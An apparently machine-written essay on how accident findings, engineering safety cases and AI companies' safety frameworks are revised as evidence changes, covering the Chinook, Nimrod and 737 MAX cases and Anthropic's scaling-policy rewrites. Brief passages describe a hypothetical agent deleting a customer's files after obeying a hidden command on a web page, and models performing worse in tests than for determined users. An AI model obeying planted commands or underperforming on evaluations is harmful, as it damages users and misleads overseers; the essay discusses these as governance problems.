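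An RAF board of inquiry thought the crew had probably chosen the wrong rate of climb, but it did not find the pilots negligent. Two senior officers who reviewed its work in 1995, Sir William Wratten and John Day, found the pilots, Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook, guilty of gross negligence. They reasoned that the pilots had flown low and fast towards high ground in bad weather when they should have turned away or climbed to a safe height. On this view, the pilots were negligent whatever happened in the last few seconds, because they should never have been in that position.

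Critics replied that nobody knew whether the pilots had been fully in control. RAF test pilots had stopped flying this new version of the Chinook because of doubts about its engine-control software. A fault could have distracted the crew or prevented them from turning, and investigators could not rule this out from the wreckage.

The dispute centred on the standard of proof. English and Scottish civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The RAF's rules at the time were stricter than either, and allowed a finding of negligence against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". An officer who was 95% sure that the pilots were negligent therefore could not find them negligent. This rule lets some negligent pilots escape criticism. But if the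 RAF condemned the pilots in 100 cases where it was 95% sure, it would wrongly condemn dead pilots, who could not defend themselves, in about five.

In 1996 a Scottish fatal accident inquiry, applying the lower civil standard of proof, could not establish the cause of the crash. Committees of the House of Commons and the House of Lords criticised the negligence finding in 2000 and 2002. The Ministry of Defence kept the finding, repeatedly saying it had seen no new evidence to justify a change.

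This answer did not address the main objection, that the evidence had never met the RAF's own standard. A new government asked a retired Scottish judge, Lord Philip, to review the case. In July 2011 his review recommended setting the finding aside, and the defence secretary, Liam Fox, did so and apologised to the families.

The review did not establish what had caused the crash. The officers may have been right that the pilots made a serious mistake, but they had recorded this as certain when they could not have known it was true. An institution that reopens findings only when new evidence appears cannot correct that kind of error.

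### Who can reopen a US finding

US rules let anyone with a direct interest petition the NTSB and argue, without new evidence, that a finding was wrong from the start. A petitioner who relies on new evidence must explain why it was not available before the Board adopted its findings, and must either support it with documents or sworn statements or explain why that is impossible.

The petitioner sends copies to the other parties. The petition, the other parties' comments and the Board's ruling go into the public file. Anyone with an interest in the case can also submit new evidence without petitioning for a particular change.

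The Board does not consider petitions that repeat earlier arguments. This rule prevents endless appeals, but it can also leave an error uncorrected, because a party who was right the first time may have nothing new to say. Tamarack had sent the Board extra material shortly before the first report appeared, and it came close to this problem when the Board later replied that its staff had already considered those concerns. The Board still accepted the petition because Tamarack claimed that specific findings were wrong.

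Petitions for reconsideration have no deadline. An article on JD Supra, by the law firm that helped Tamarack with its petition, mentions a 2015 petition about the 1959 crash that killed the singer Buddy Holly. A 2013 petition concerned TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996. The Board met the TWA petitioners in person, according to NTSB's *Response to Petition for Reconsideration* (2014). It did not change its finding on the cause in either case.

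Figures on how often petitions succeed are scarce. NTSB's *Revisions & Reconsiderations* lists seven major reports that the Board revised between November 1999 and January 2009, three of them about trains or a pipeline. All but the United 585 revision followed petitions. Four of the seven revisions came about eight years or more after the accident, including one that came 19 years after. The list omits shorter reports, which cover most crashes, and doesn't give the total number of petitions received, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

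AOPA called the N525EG decision rare, "if not unprecedented". The JD Supra article also calls it unusual, but only because the Board changed both its factual findings and the cause. When the Board grants a petition, it normally changes one or the other.

Successful petitions are few compared with the Board's workload. *Fly By*, by Featherston and Sterman, reports that the Board has fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 aviation events a year. From 2015 to 2023 it sent nobody to the scene of at least 22% of fatal crashes in an average year, although the pandemic year of 2020 raises that figure. A low number of revisions could mean that the findings are nearly always right or, equally, that hardly anyone has the money, knowledge and patience to challenge them.

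Manufacturers are better placed than most to do so, because they often take part in the original investigation. The Board relies on them for technical knowledge and requires them to sign an agreement not to withhold information from it. In 2000 the research organisation RAND warned that the risk of lawsuits gives such participants a conflict of interest. An investigation can therefore be wrong in a manufacturer's favour, and the manufacturer then has no reason to petition.

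### Incidents involving AI

Most AI incidents never get an official investigation. The best-known public records are databases built largely on news reports. The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI launched in 2020, groups articles about the same event under one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that picks incidents out of the news automatically.

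Journalists can often establish that someone was harmed but rarely see the system's logs, so the first explanation may come from the company, the victim or a bystander. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that any driver would have struggled to avoid her. But in November 2019 the NTSB reported that the car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact and never recognised her as a pedestrian. It gave the probable cause as the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and said that Uber's weak safety management had contributed. A database entry based on the first week's coverage would have missed nearly all of these findings.

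Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 entries for *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025). They concluded that some uncertainty about causes, harm and technical details is unavoidable, and that editors need ways to record it instead of forcing every incident into a definite category.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing the web or making purchases, the missing information is often held privately. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that public reports leave out much of what investigators need. They want developers to keep activity logs and details of the tools an agent used, and to share these records with investigators on request.

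Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files, and journalists first report that it misunderstood an instruction. Six weeks later, the logs show that the agent had read a web page containing a hidden command to delete them. The developer should protect the agent against hidden commands instead of training it to follow instructions better. If an incident database replaces the old cause without keeping a dated copy, a researcher who counted incidents by cause in the first month can no longer explain why her totals have changed. If the database never updates the entry, its users will keep counting the wrong cause.

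Regulators have started to plan for corrections to early findings by accepting reports in stages. The EU's AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk system send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models commit to sending an initial report within days of learning about a serious incident, updating it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and filing a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and lets them amend the report when they learn more.

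Staged reports remove some of the pressure to name a cause before anyone knows it. But a final report 60 days after the United 585 crash would not have identified the cause, because the decisive evidence came from other aircraft several years later. For AI incidents, somebody with the authority to reopen old reports would have to compare them with new ones. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether this happens, because companies send these reports to regulators in confidence. California plans to publish only anonymised summaries, so readers will not be able to see whether a company has changed its explanation of a particular incident, or why.

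## Do safety cases get revised when the evidence changes?

The owners of a safety case should correct it before something goes wrong, because the case justifies running a system today and an error in it can hurt somebody. Accident findings are different, since investigators usually reopen one only after something else has gone wrong. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid write that new regulations, new safety evidence and design changes can all challenge a safety case during a system's life, and that many safety engineers find it hard to keep up with them.

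### A small safety case and its revision

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses the example of an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. To support it, the developers list the pump's hazards in a log and argue that they have reduced the risk from each one as far as is reasonably practicable. The log starts with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Each hazard gets its own claim, which the developers break down until they can support every part with evidence.

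Some invented numbers show how the first of these claims might work. Once in every 1,000 years of pump use, the motor fails to stop and delivers too much insulin, which makes the patient's blood sugar fall too low unless a flow sensor stops the motor. Each year the sensor fails in 2% of pumps, and nobody finds out until a technician tests it.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The pump gives a dangerous overdose at most 10 times per million years of use |
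| Argument | An overdose requires a motor fault in a pump whose sensor has already failed |
| Evidence | Laboratory measurements of how often motors and sensors fail |
| Assumption | Technicians test every sensor once every six months |

With a test every six months, a failed sensor stays in use for three months on average, so about 0.5% of pumps lack a working sensor at any moment. The overdose rate is 0.001 × 0.005, or 5 per million years of use, which is within the limit.

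An audit then finds that hospitals test the sensors only every two years. A failed sensor therefore stays in use for a year on average, 2% of pumps lack a working sensor, and the overdose rate is 20 per million. The claim is false, even though the pump is unchanged and the laboratory evidence is as good as before.

The engineers must next find out what else relied on the six-monthly test. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of the literature, distinguishes the parts of a case that a change affects directly from those it affects indirectly. The audit directly contradicts the assumption about testing. The overdose claim depended on that assumption, and the main claim depended on the overdose claim. If the same sensor also detects blocked tubes, the engineers must reconsider the claim about high blood sugar, but they can leave the infection claim alone. Software can help trace these links, though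 the review found that the available methods flag more parts than a change affects. Companies were still doing the work by hand, which was expensive and led to mistakes.

The manufacturer could ask hospitals to test more often, but it has just learned that they may not. Suppose it adds a daily self-test that catches 90% of sensor failures and leaves the rest for the technician to find every two years. About 0.2% of pumps would then lack a working sensor, and the overdose rate would fall to about 2 per million. The 90% is a new claim that needs its own evidence, perhaps from engineers who break sensors on purpose and count how many the self-test catches. Hawkins suggests that operators may need to restrict the system or stop using it until that evidence is available. Here, hospitals could withdraw any pump whose sensor has gone untested for more than six months.

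Someone who did not write the new argument should then review it, and the regulator or whoever is responsible for the risk can approve it. The manufacturer dates the new version, records the audit as the reason for the change and keeps the old version. If a patient had an overdose last spring, investigators need to read the safety case the hospital was relying on then.

Hawkins would also keep a record of objections that the developers considered and rejected. In his example, the developers worry that users might modify the pump, but dismiss the concern because tests show the pump is tamper-proof. If a modified pump turns up five years later, their successors will know which tests to doubt.

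### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

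The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Thirty years without losing an aircraft to a fire like this was weak evidence of safety even at the time. A fleet with a 5% chance of such a loss each year would still have had a 21% chance of getting through those 30 years without one. The aircraft were also older than they had been for most of that period, and the RAF was flying them harder. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had also failed to cause alarm, as Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry conference in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

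The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed XV230. Officials signed the case off during a PowerPoint presentation. The engineers and crews at the Nimrods' home base did not help write it, and very few knew it existed.

This document was never locked, so its owners could have revised it at any time before the crash, and each risk they left open was a reminder to do so. The first fault was bias, because the authors set out to document a conclusion they already held. Neglect followed, because the people most likely to notice a leak had never heard of the safety case and could not check what they saw against it. A better procedure for handling new evidence would not have been enough, because the history of leaks predated the authors' work.

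Haddon-Cave wanted the military to keep safety cases but to rename them "Risk Cases", write them in-house and give maintainers and operators a major role. He hoped the new name would remind people that their job was to manage risk rather than assume safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases.

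### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is the problem. In *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she writes that "there is always a way to argue that something is safe", whether or not it is. People who set out to prove a system safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret what they find accordingly. She concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of an argument for safety.

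Leveson prefers to start by looking for ways a system could become dangerous. Her method, when applied to a US missile defence system, revealed so many routes to an accidental launch that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of them, every component would have been working as intended. This is Leveson's account of her own method, but it illustrates what engineers can miss if they only collect proof that each part is reliable.

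If she is right, bias affects revisions as well as the first version. An engineer who believes an aircraft is safe may treat a fuel leak as a maintenance job and never ask whether it contradicts the safety case. Even with a perfect system for recording changes, the engineer might see nothing worth recording.

The engineer Peter Ladkin doubted that confirmation bias applied to system safety as widely as people were suggesting. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a mailing-list discussion, he described the term's original meaning as a cycle in which you believe something, act as if it were true, experience the world that way and end up believing it more. The Nimrod seems to fit even this narrower meaning, because people thought the aircraft was safe, kept flying it and took each successful flight as further proof.

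However, Leveson overstates what the Nimrod accident proves. Her slides attribute it mainly to the use of safety cases, but Haddon-Cave counted the outsourced safety case as one of seven factors, along with poor design, ageing aircraft and budget cuts. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson, who used to regulate offshore oil and gas in Britain, calls the Nimrod safety case a seriously flawed example of the method. He argues that a strong regulator can counter confirmation bias by challenging the case, and he thinks Leveson gives too little attention to the regulator's role.

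They also disagree about results. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that the North Sea figures do not support her claim. But the figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory there, so they cannot show whether accidents became more or less common when the rules changed. Both accept that few rigorous studies exist. Buhl and colleagues also found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

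Hawkins accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and tries to correct it within the safety case. Each time the developers break down a claim, they must ask what could make it false. They look for two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence against the claim itself, such as a record of a failure that was supposed to be impossible. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the discovery that a test used the wrong model of pump, and it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

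For the insulin pump, this exercise turns up four doubts and one piece of counter-evidence: materials in earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions. The developers add this hazard to the log and write a new claim about it. The omission also makes them ask what else might be missing from the log. They can't prove it is complete, so they defend how they searched for hazards and set up a system for users to report new ones. People outside the team then review the whole case.

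This is a sensible answer to Leveson, but Hawkins tests it only on a simple example. Developers can also fill a safety case with doubts they already know how to answer. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of confirmation bias. Researchers could compare the two approaches by giving several teams the same design with ten hidden hazards. Half the teams would write a safety case with recorded challenges, half would use Leveson's method, and the researchers would count the hazards each team found.

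The Nimrod safety case also suggests that recording a doubt is not enough. It listed the unresolved risks, and officials approved it anyway. Hawkins's method therefore needs the kind of regulator Wilkinson describes, one who can refuse approval while a serious challenge remains unanswered.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The system on the Boeing 737 MAX changed, but the documents the regulator was using were not updated to match. US rules require safety assessments that show compliance with regulations, so Boeing did not write a safety case in the strict sense. But the assessments served a similar purpose, since the FAA relied on them to decide whether the aircraft could carry passengers.

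The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail. In the original design, it acted only at high speed, when sensors detected both a high g-force and a steep angle between the wings and the oncoming air. It could tilt the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle sensor could now set it off, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected the tilt.

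The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. Those engineers were in much the same position as a regulator who still thinks technicians test the pump's sensors every six months.

Boeing reconsidered the hazard internally but kept its rating of "major", two levels below "catastrophic". That rating assumed pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counter it. In 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted when the tail moved by itself, but without the other warnings that a failed angle sensor would set off. On 29 October 2018 a sensor fault triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia, and 189 people died. On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened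 on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killing 157.

The record was wrong mainly because Boeing neglected to update it. Boeing could have sent the FAA an amended assessment in 2016. The assumption about pilots was probably also too optimistic, and an accurate description of MCAS alone would not have corrected it. But certification engineers who knew that the software could move the tail four times as far would have had an obvious reason to ask how pilots would cope.

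Between the two crashes, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which officials expected within months. They could reasonably hope that warned pilots would manage until then, and the estimate looks more damning now than before the second crash. Still, the FAA had revised its judgment of the risk without first deciding what level of risk would ground the aircraft.

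### Reviews and indicators agreed in advance

A fixed review date makes it harder for an owner to put off a revision. British rules require operators of offshore installations to review their safety cases thoroughly at least every five years, and nuclear sites normally carry out a major review every ten. These reviews help with slow changes such as corrosion, or with small modifications that nobody has considered together. They would not have helped with MCAS, because Boeing made the software stronger only about two and a half years before the first crash. Hawkins therefore also wants a review whenever the system or its use changes, or whenever evidence appears against a claim.

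Reviews held on schedule can also miss problems in a safety case. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who gave evidence to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, and who complained that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An audit of that kind could have found the Nimrod's paperwork in order.

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, leaves less to the reviewer's judgment. Developers attach safety performance indicators to the claims in their safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is either true or false. An indicator may stay true for years, but if it becomes false, the measurement has falsified the claim attached to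 it.

Choosing what to measure is hard. In the pump example, overdoses are too rare to show quickly whether the risk has risen, even though they are the obvious thing to count. Suppose hospitals use 20,000 pumps. They would expect 0.1 overdoses a year at the rate in the safety case, and 0.4 if the sensors were tested only every two years. Even at the higher rate, there is a 67% chance of a year with no overdoses, so the count would provide very little evidence until several patients had been hurt.

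The assumption about testing is much easier to check. The manufacturer could inspect the records of 100 randomly chosen pumps every three months and agree in advance that the assumption is false if more than 10 are overdue for a test. If only 5% of all pumps are overdue, the chance of finding more than 10 in the sample is about 1%. If 20% are overdue, the chance of finding 10 or fewer is less than 1%. The manufacturer would learn that its argument had failed while the risk to patients was still small.

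A breach disproves only the claim attached to the indicator. The pump might still meet its overdose limit if, for example, the motors are more reliable than the laboratory tests suggested. But the manufacturer could no longer rely on its old argument and would have to make this new one and get it approved.

The rules for changing a threshold should differ from those for changing the claim attached to it, because the threshold is a prior commitment and the claim is a finding. The manufacturer should amend the claim as soon as the evidence counts against it. If it instead raises the threshold from 10 overdue pumps to 30 after finding 25, it is like Searle's shopper rewriting his list. The old threshold and the breach should stay on record, and someone else should approve any new threshold.

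Indicators can't detect a hazard that nobody has thought of. No check of sensor records would have revealed that patients were allergic to the pump's materials. Developers can also set thresholds so loose that the system never breaches them, and a reviewer has to notice this before the system goes into use.

### Dynamic safety cases for AI

An AI model can become more capable after its release even if the developer doesn't change it, because users find better ways to prompt it and connect it to new tools. The expiry condition in Buhl and colleagues' example safety case allows for one year of such improvement, plus further training with 10% of the computing power used for the original training. The developer can check the training limit in its own logs, but the limit on user-driven improvement is harder to check because somebody has to keep testing the model with the latest techniques.

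*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that partly automates such revisions. It combines UL 4600's indicators with a safety argument that software can check for consistency. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, and the evidence is that the model failed a set of hacking tasks. If the model completes more of the tasks in a later test than the threshold allows, the software marks the claim as false and finds the other claims that depended on it. Staff then decide whether to add safeguards, restrict the model or write a different argument.

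This would help most with the problem at Boeing, where a change in the system did not reach everyone who relied on the documents. It would help less with the problem of the Nimrod, because software can track which claims depend on a test but cannot assess whether the test was sound. Cârlan and colleagues accept that getting the first argument right still matters most, especially for the most severe risks.

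Such risks are also too rare for a developer to measure by waiting to see what happens. Buhl and colleagues' example defines an unacceptable risk as at least a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. As with the pump, the indicators have to measure something the argument relies on, such as whether the model can complete a dangerous task or how often its safeguards fail. If the model performs worse in tests than it would for a determined user, the indicator may stay true after the claim has become false.

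Feakins and colleagues make the more basic criticism that most proposals for AI safety cases concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. In other industries, engineers start the safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not simply because it didn't crash during testing. Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers could end up with "paper safety", a document that approves decisions they have already made.

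Revision also depends on when developers start writing the safety case. If they begin before training, an early sign that the model is learning about biological weapons can lead them to change the training data. If they begin just before release, they have already paid for training, and the cheapest response to bad evidence is usually to add another safeguard or make a more favourable argument.

Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the arguments. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but does not explain why the evidence justifies the claim. A reviewer needs that explanation when the evidence changes. Automatic updates would not supply it, and might make an incomplete argument look more trustworthy by keeping it up to date.

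The critique is less fair to proposals that already leave room for work before and after release. Buhl and colleagues note that safety cases could inform decisions about whether to begin training, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that they briefly discuss the rest of a system's life. The critique also treats practice in older industries as the standard to meet, although nobody has shown how well that practice works. Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote the critique, made this point in *Safety Cases*, a paper with two colleagues that called for research into whether safety cases meet the needs they are supposed to serve.

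No developer of a leading general-purpose model appears to have published a full safety case for a deployed system together with its later versions and the reasons for each change, so it is hard to judge how developers revise their safety cases. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* collects the views of researchers working on the subject. It describes the existing work as sketches and prototypes, and the researchers disagree about how much good safety cases will do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, though Google DeepMind has since changed its wording on updating them.

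In 2025 Anthropic published a safety argument about its deployed models, a pilot report arguing that they posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage. But a company that writes a new report for each new model may not keep the old reports up to date, and people may go on using an older model for months after the company has shifted its attention. Waymo, whose self-driving cars use narrower AI systems, published its approach to building a safety case in 2023. That publication explains the method but does not include the complete case for outsiders to check.

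Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them. Nuclear and military safety cases are often confidential too, but an outside regulator can usually read them and demand changes. An AI company could give a regulator or an independent auditor the same access, and publish only the main claims, the thresholds and the date of any breach. Outsiders would then at least know when a claim had failed and how long the company took to respond.

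## AI safety frameworks: can outsiders tell learning from weakening?

AI companies keep most of their safety arguments private, but they publish their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can see these documents change but often can't tell why. A company might relax a threshold because it learned that the threshold was badly chosen or because it noticed that its next model would cross it, and the new wording could be the same in both cases.

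Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has replaced it eight times since. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund that the Centre for the Governance of AI published.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

The original policy relied on if-then commitments. If a model passed a stated capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level. The policy described level 3 in detail, including filters against dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model, but left level 4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to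 train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

The first version, in 2023, already had an escape clause, but only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the clause to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund list the main changes:

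| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | No general commitment to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one requiring a written case that risks were acceptable | One threshold, close to the old higher one, with no such case required |
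| Reporting | Separate reports on new models | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |
| Plans | Broad standards for future models | A public Roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |
| External review | Not required for Risk Reports, which did not yet exist | Required if a report on a "highly capable" model has significant redactions |

Anthropic kept the level 3 safeguards it already had. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone, and Anthropic cited RAND, which had called its top level of security "currently not possible".

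RAND published that judgment in May 2024, before Anthropic issued versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The judgment was therefore not new evidence in 2026, though Anthropic may have been slow to accept its implications.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. He says the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says that getting one company to pause by itself was never a main aim.

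Karnofsky thinks a commitment helps only if the people making it can foresee what will be right when they have to act on it. He now thinks this is harder than he once believed. A badly chosen commitment can take staff away from more useful safety work, or tempt them to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

Karnofsky thought level 3 worked fairly well because it was ambitious but achievable. Anthropic needed help from many teams with other priorities to make a model resist jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around its safeguards). Because of the policy, they all knew the goal mattered. Staff generally understood level 4, by contrast, to require protection against hackers backed by governments, and the company's leaders thought models might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for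 years. Staff could therefore either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

He also thinks the old policy was distorting Anthropic's findings about its models. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down alone. That could have damaged it severely and, he believed, done the public little good. He reports enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. A Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk, and its findings don't automatically trigger a pause.

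Karnofsky expects rivals to treat one company's pause as an opportunity. He also expects a long period in which Anthropic can no longer show that risks are low but cannot convince others that they are high, so a pause would probably look like a false alarm. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances but doubts that anyone can specify them in advance. He preferred to change the policy early because invoking the escape clause at the last moment would teach other companies that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient.

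The argument about pressure is similar to the case for confidential reporting by pilots, but in aviation the regulator granted the leniency, whereas Anthropic reduced a penalty it had imposed on itself. The pause was also supposed to protect other people, so without it the company may report a danger more honestly but do less about it.

Anthropic could instead have kept the pause and let an independent body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky considers outside review promising but still experimental, and he thinks few qualified reviewers are free of conflicts of interest. Outside review also wouldn't address his other objection, that the pause itself would often be a mistake.

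He would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that a looser rule is worse. This is close to Rubin's view of departures from research plans and has a similar difficulty. Readers of a scientific paper can often ask for the data, but Anthropic holds much of the evidence about whether its revisions are good.

### People who relied on the promise

Some of the strongest critics agree that the old policy was unworkable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that the company was right to abandon the policy but should still answer for breaking its word.

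Their complaint is that other people had relied on it. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic wrote that the first version did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and dismissed such criticism as lazy. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

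Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, adds that Anthropic used the commitments to recruit people who cared about safety and to argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agrees that the policy played some role in recruitment but disputes that it made regulation less likely. He also says that the policy's first version and many statements by staff made the commitments sound much firmer than they proved to be, and that this showed poor judgment.

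A judgment on the merits leaves out this reliance. Someone who joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment may now agree that pausing would be unwise, but she might not have joined had she known the commitment would be dropped. She is a little like the nurse who admits a mistake under one set of rules and is then judged under another. Thomas also says that early discussion of a new approach was widely visible to staff from January 2025. The public learned of it more than a year later, so outsiders who relied on the policy during 2025 knew less than staff did.

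Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has also given up the only means of enforcing its promises. Nobody could sue the company for breaking a voluntary promise, so enforcement depended on people getting angry if it broke one. Karnofsky treats that anger as a sign that people had misread the policy, and as a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz would now call everything in the policy an intention rather than a promise.

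In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It published one in February and another in August, so anyone can check that it kept this commitment. In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the reports, because Anthropic had disclosed a lot of alarming information it could have withheld.

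### A mixed verdict and a moved threshold

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worry that a report admitting unacceptable risk will alarm people less than a pause would have, making Anthropic more likely to release dangerous models, though they had never thought a pause was likely. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

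They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the commitment openly and add other measures. They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models.

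As a fourth option, Anthropic could have published the proposed rewrite several months before it took effect and answered objections while the old rules still applied. The people who had relied on the pause commitment would at least have had some notice.

In the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, made the harsher charge that the goalposts had been moved. The best evidence for this is probably a change to Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold originally covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to develop such weapons. In version 3.3, from May 2026, Anthropic narrowed it to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In a short note on the change, the company says the new wording better tracks the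 threat of concern.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported in August that its models might significantly help the relevant people but did not meet the new threshold. Some of those models might therefore have met the old threshold.

The new wording may still be better than the old, because a model that saves an expert team some time poses a different danger from one that replaces an expert the team could never have hired. Anthropic also had less to gain from the change than it would have had before February, since crossing the threshold no longer implies a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) would instead require the company to extend its level 3 protections to more uses and share its analysis of the most worrying threats with policymakers. But if the consequences were so limited,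 Anthropic could also have declared that it had crossed the old threshold and then proposed a better one.

Mowshowitz similarly accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he wants a much stronger justification for relaxing it when a model is about to cross the rule's threshold, and he wants companies to bear some real burdens even after they have come to think the rule is silly.

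### The new policy's first big test

Version 3.4, dated 8 July, was still Anthropic's current policy in December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). But the company had already declared that it had met one of its most important thresholds.

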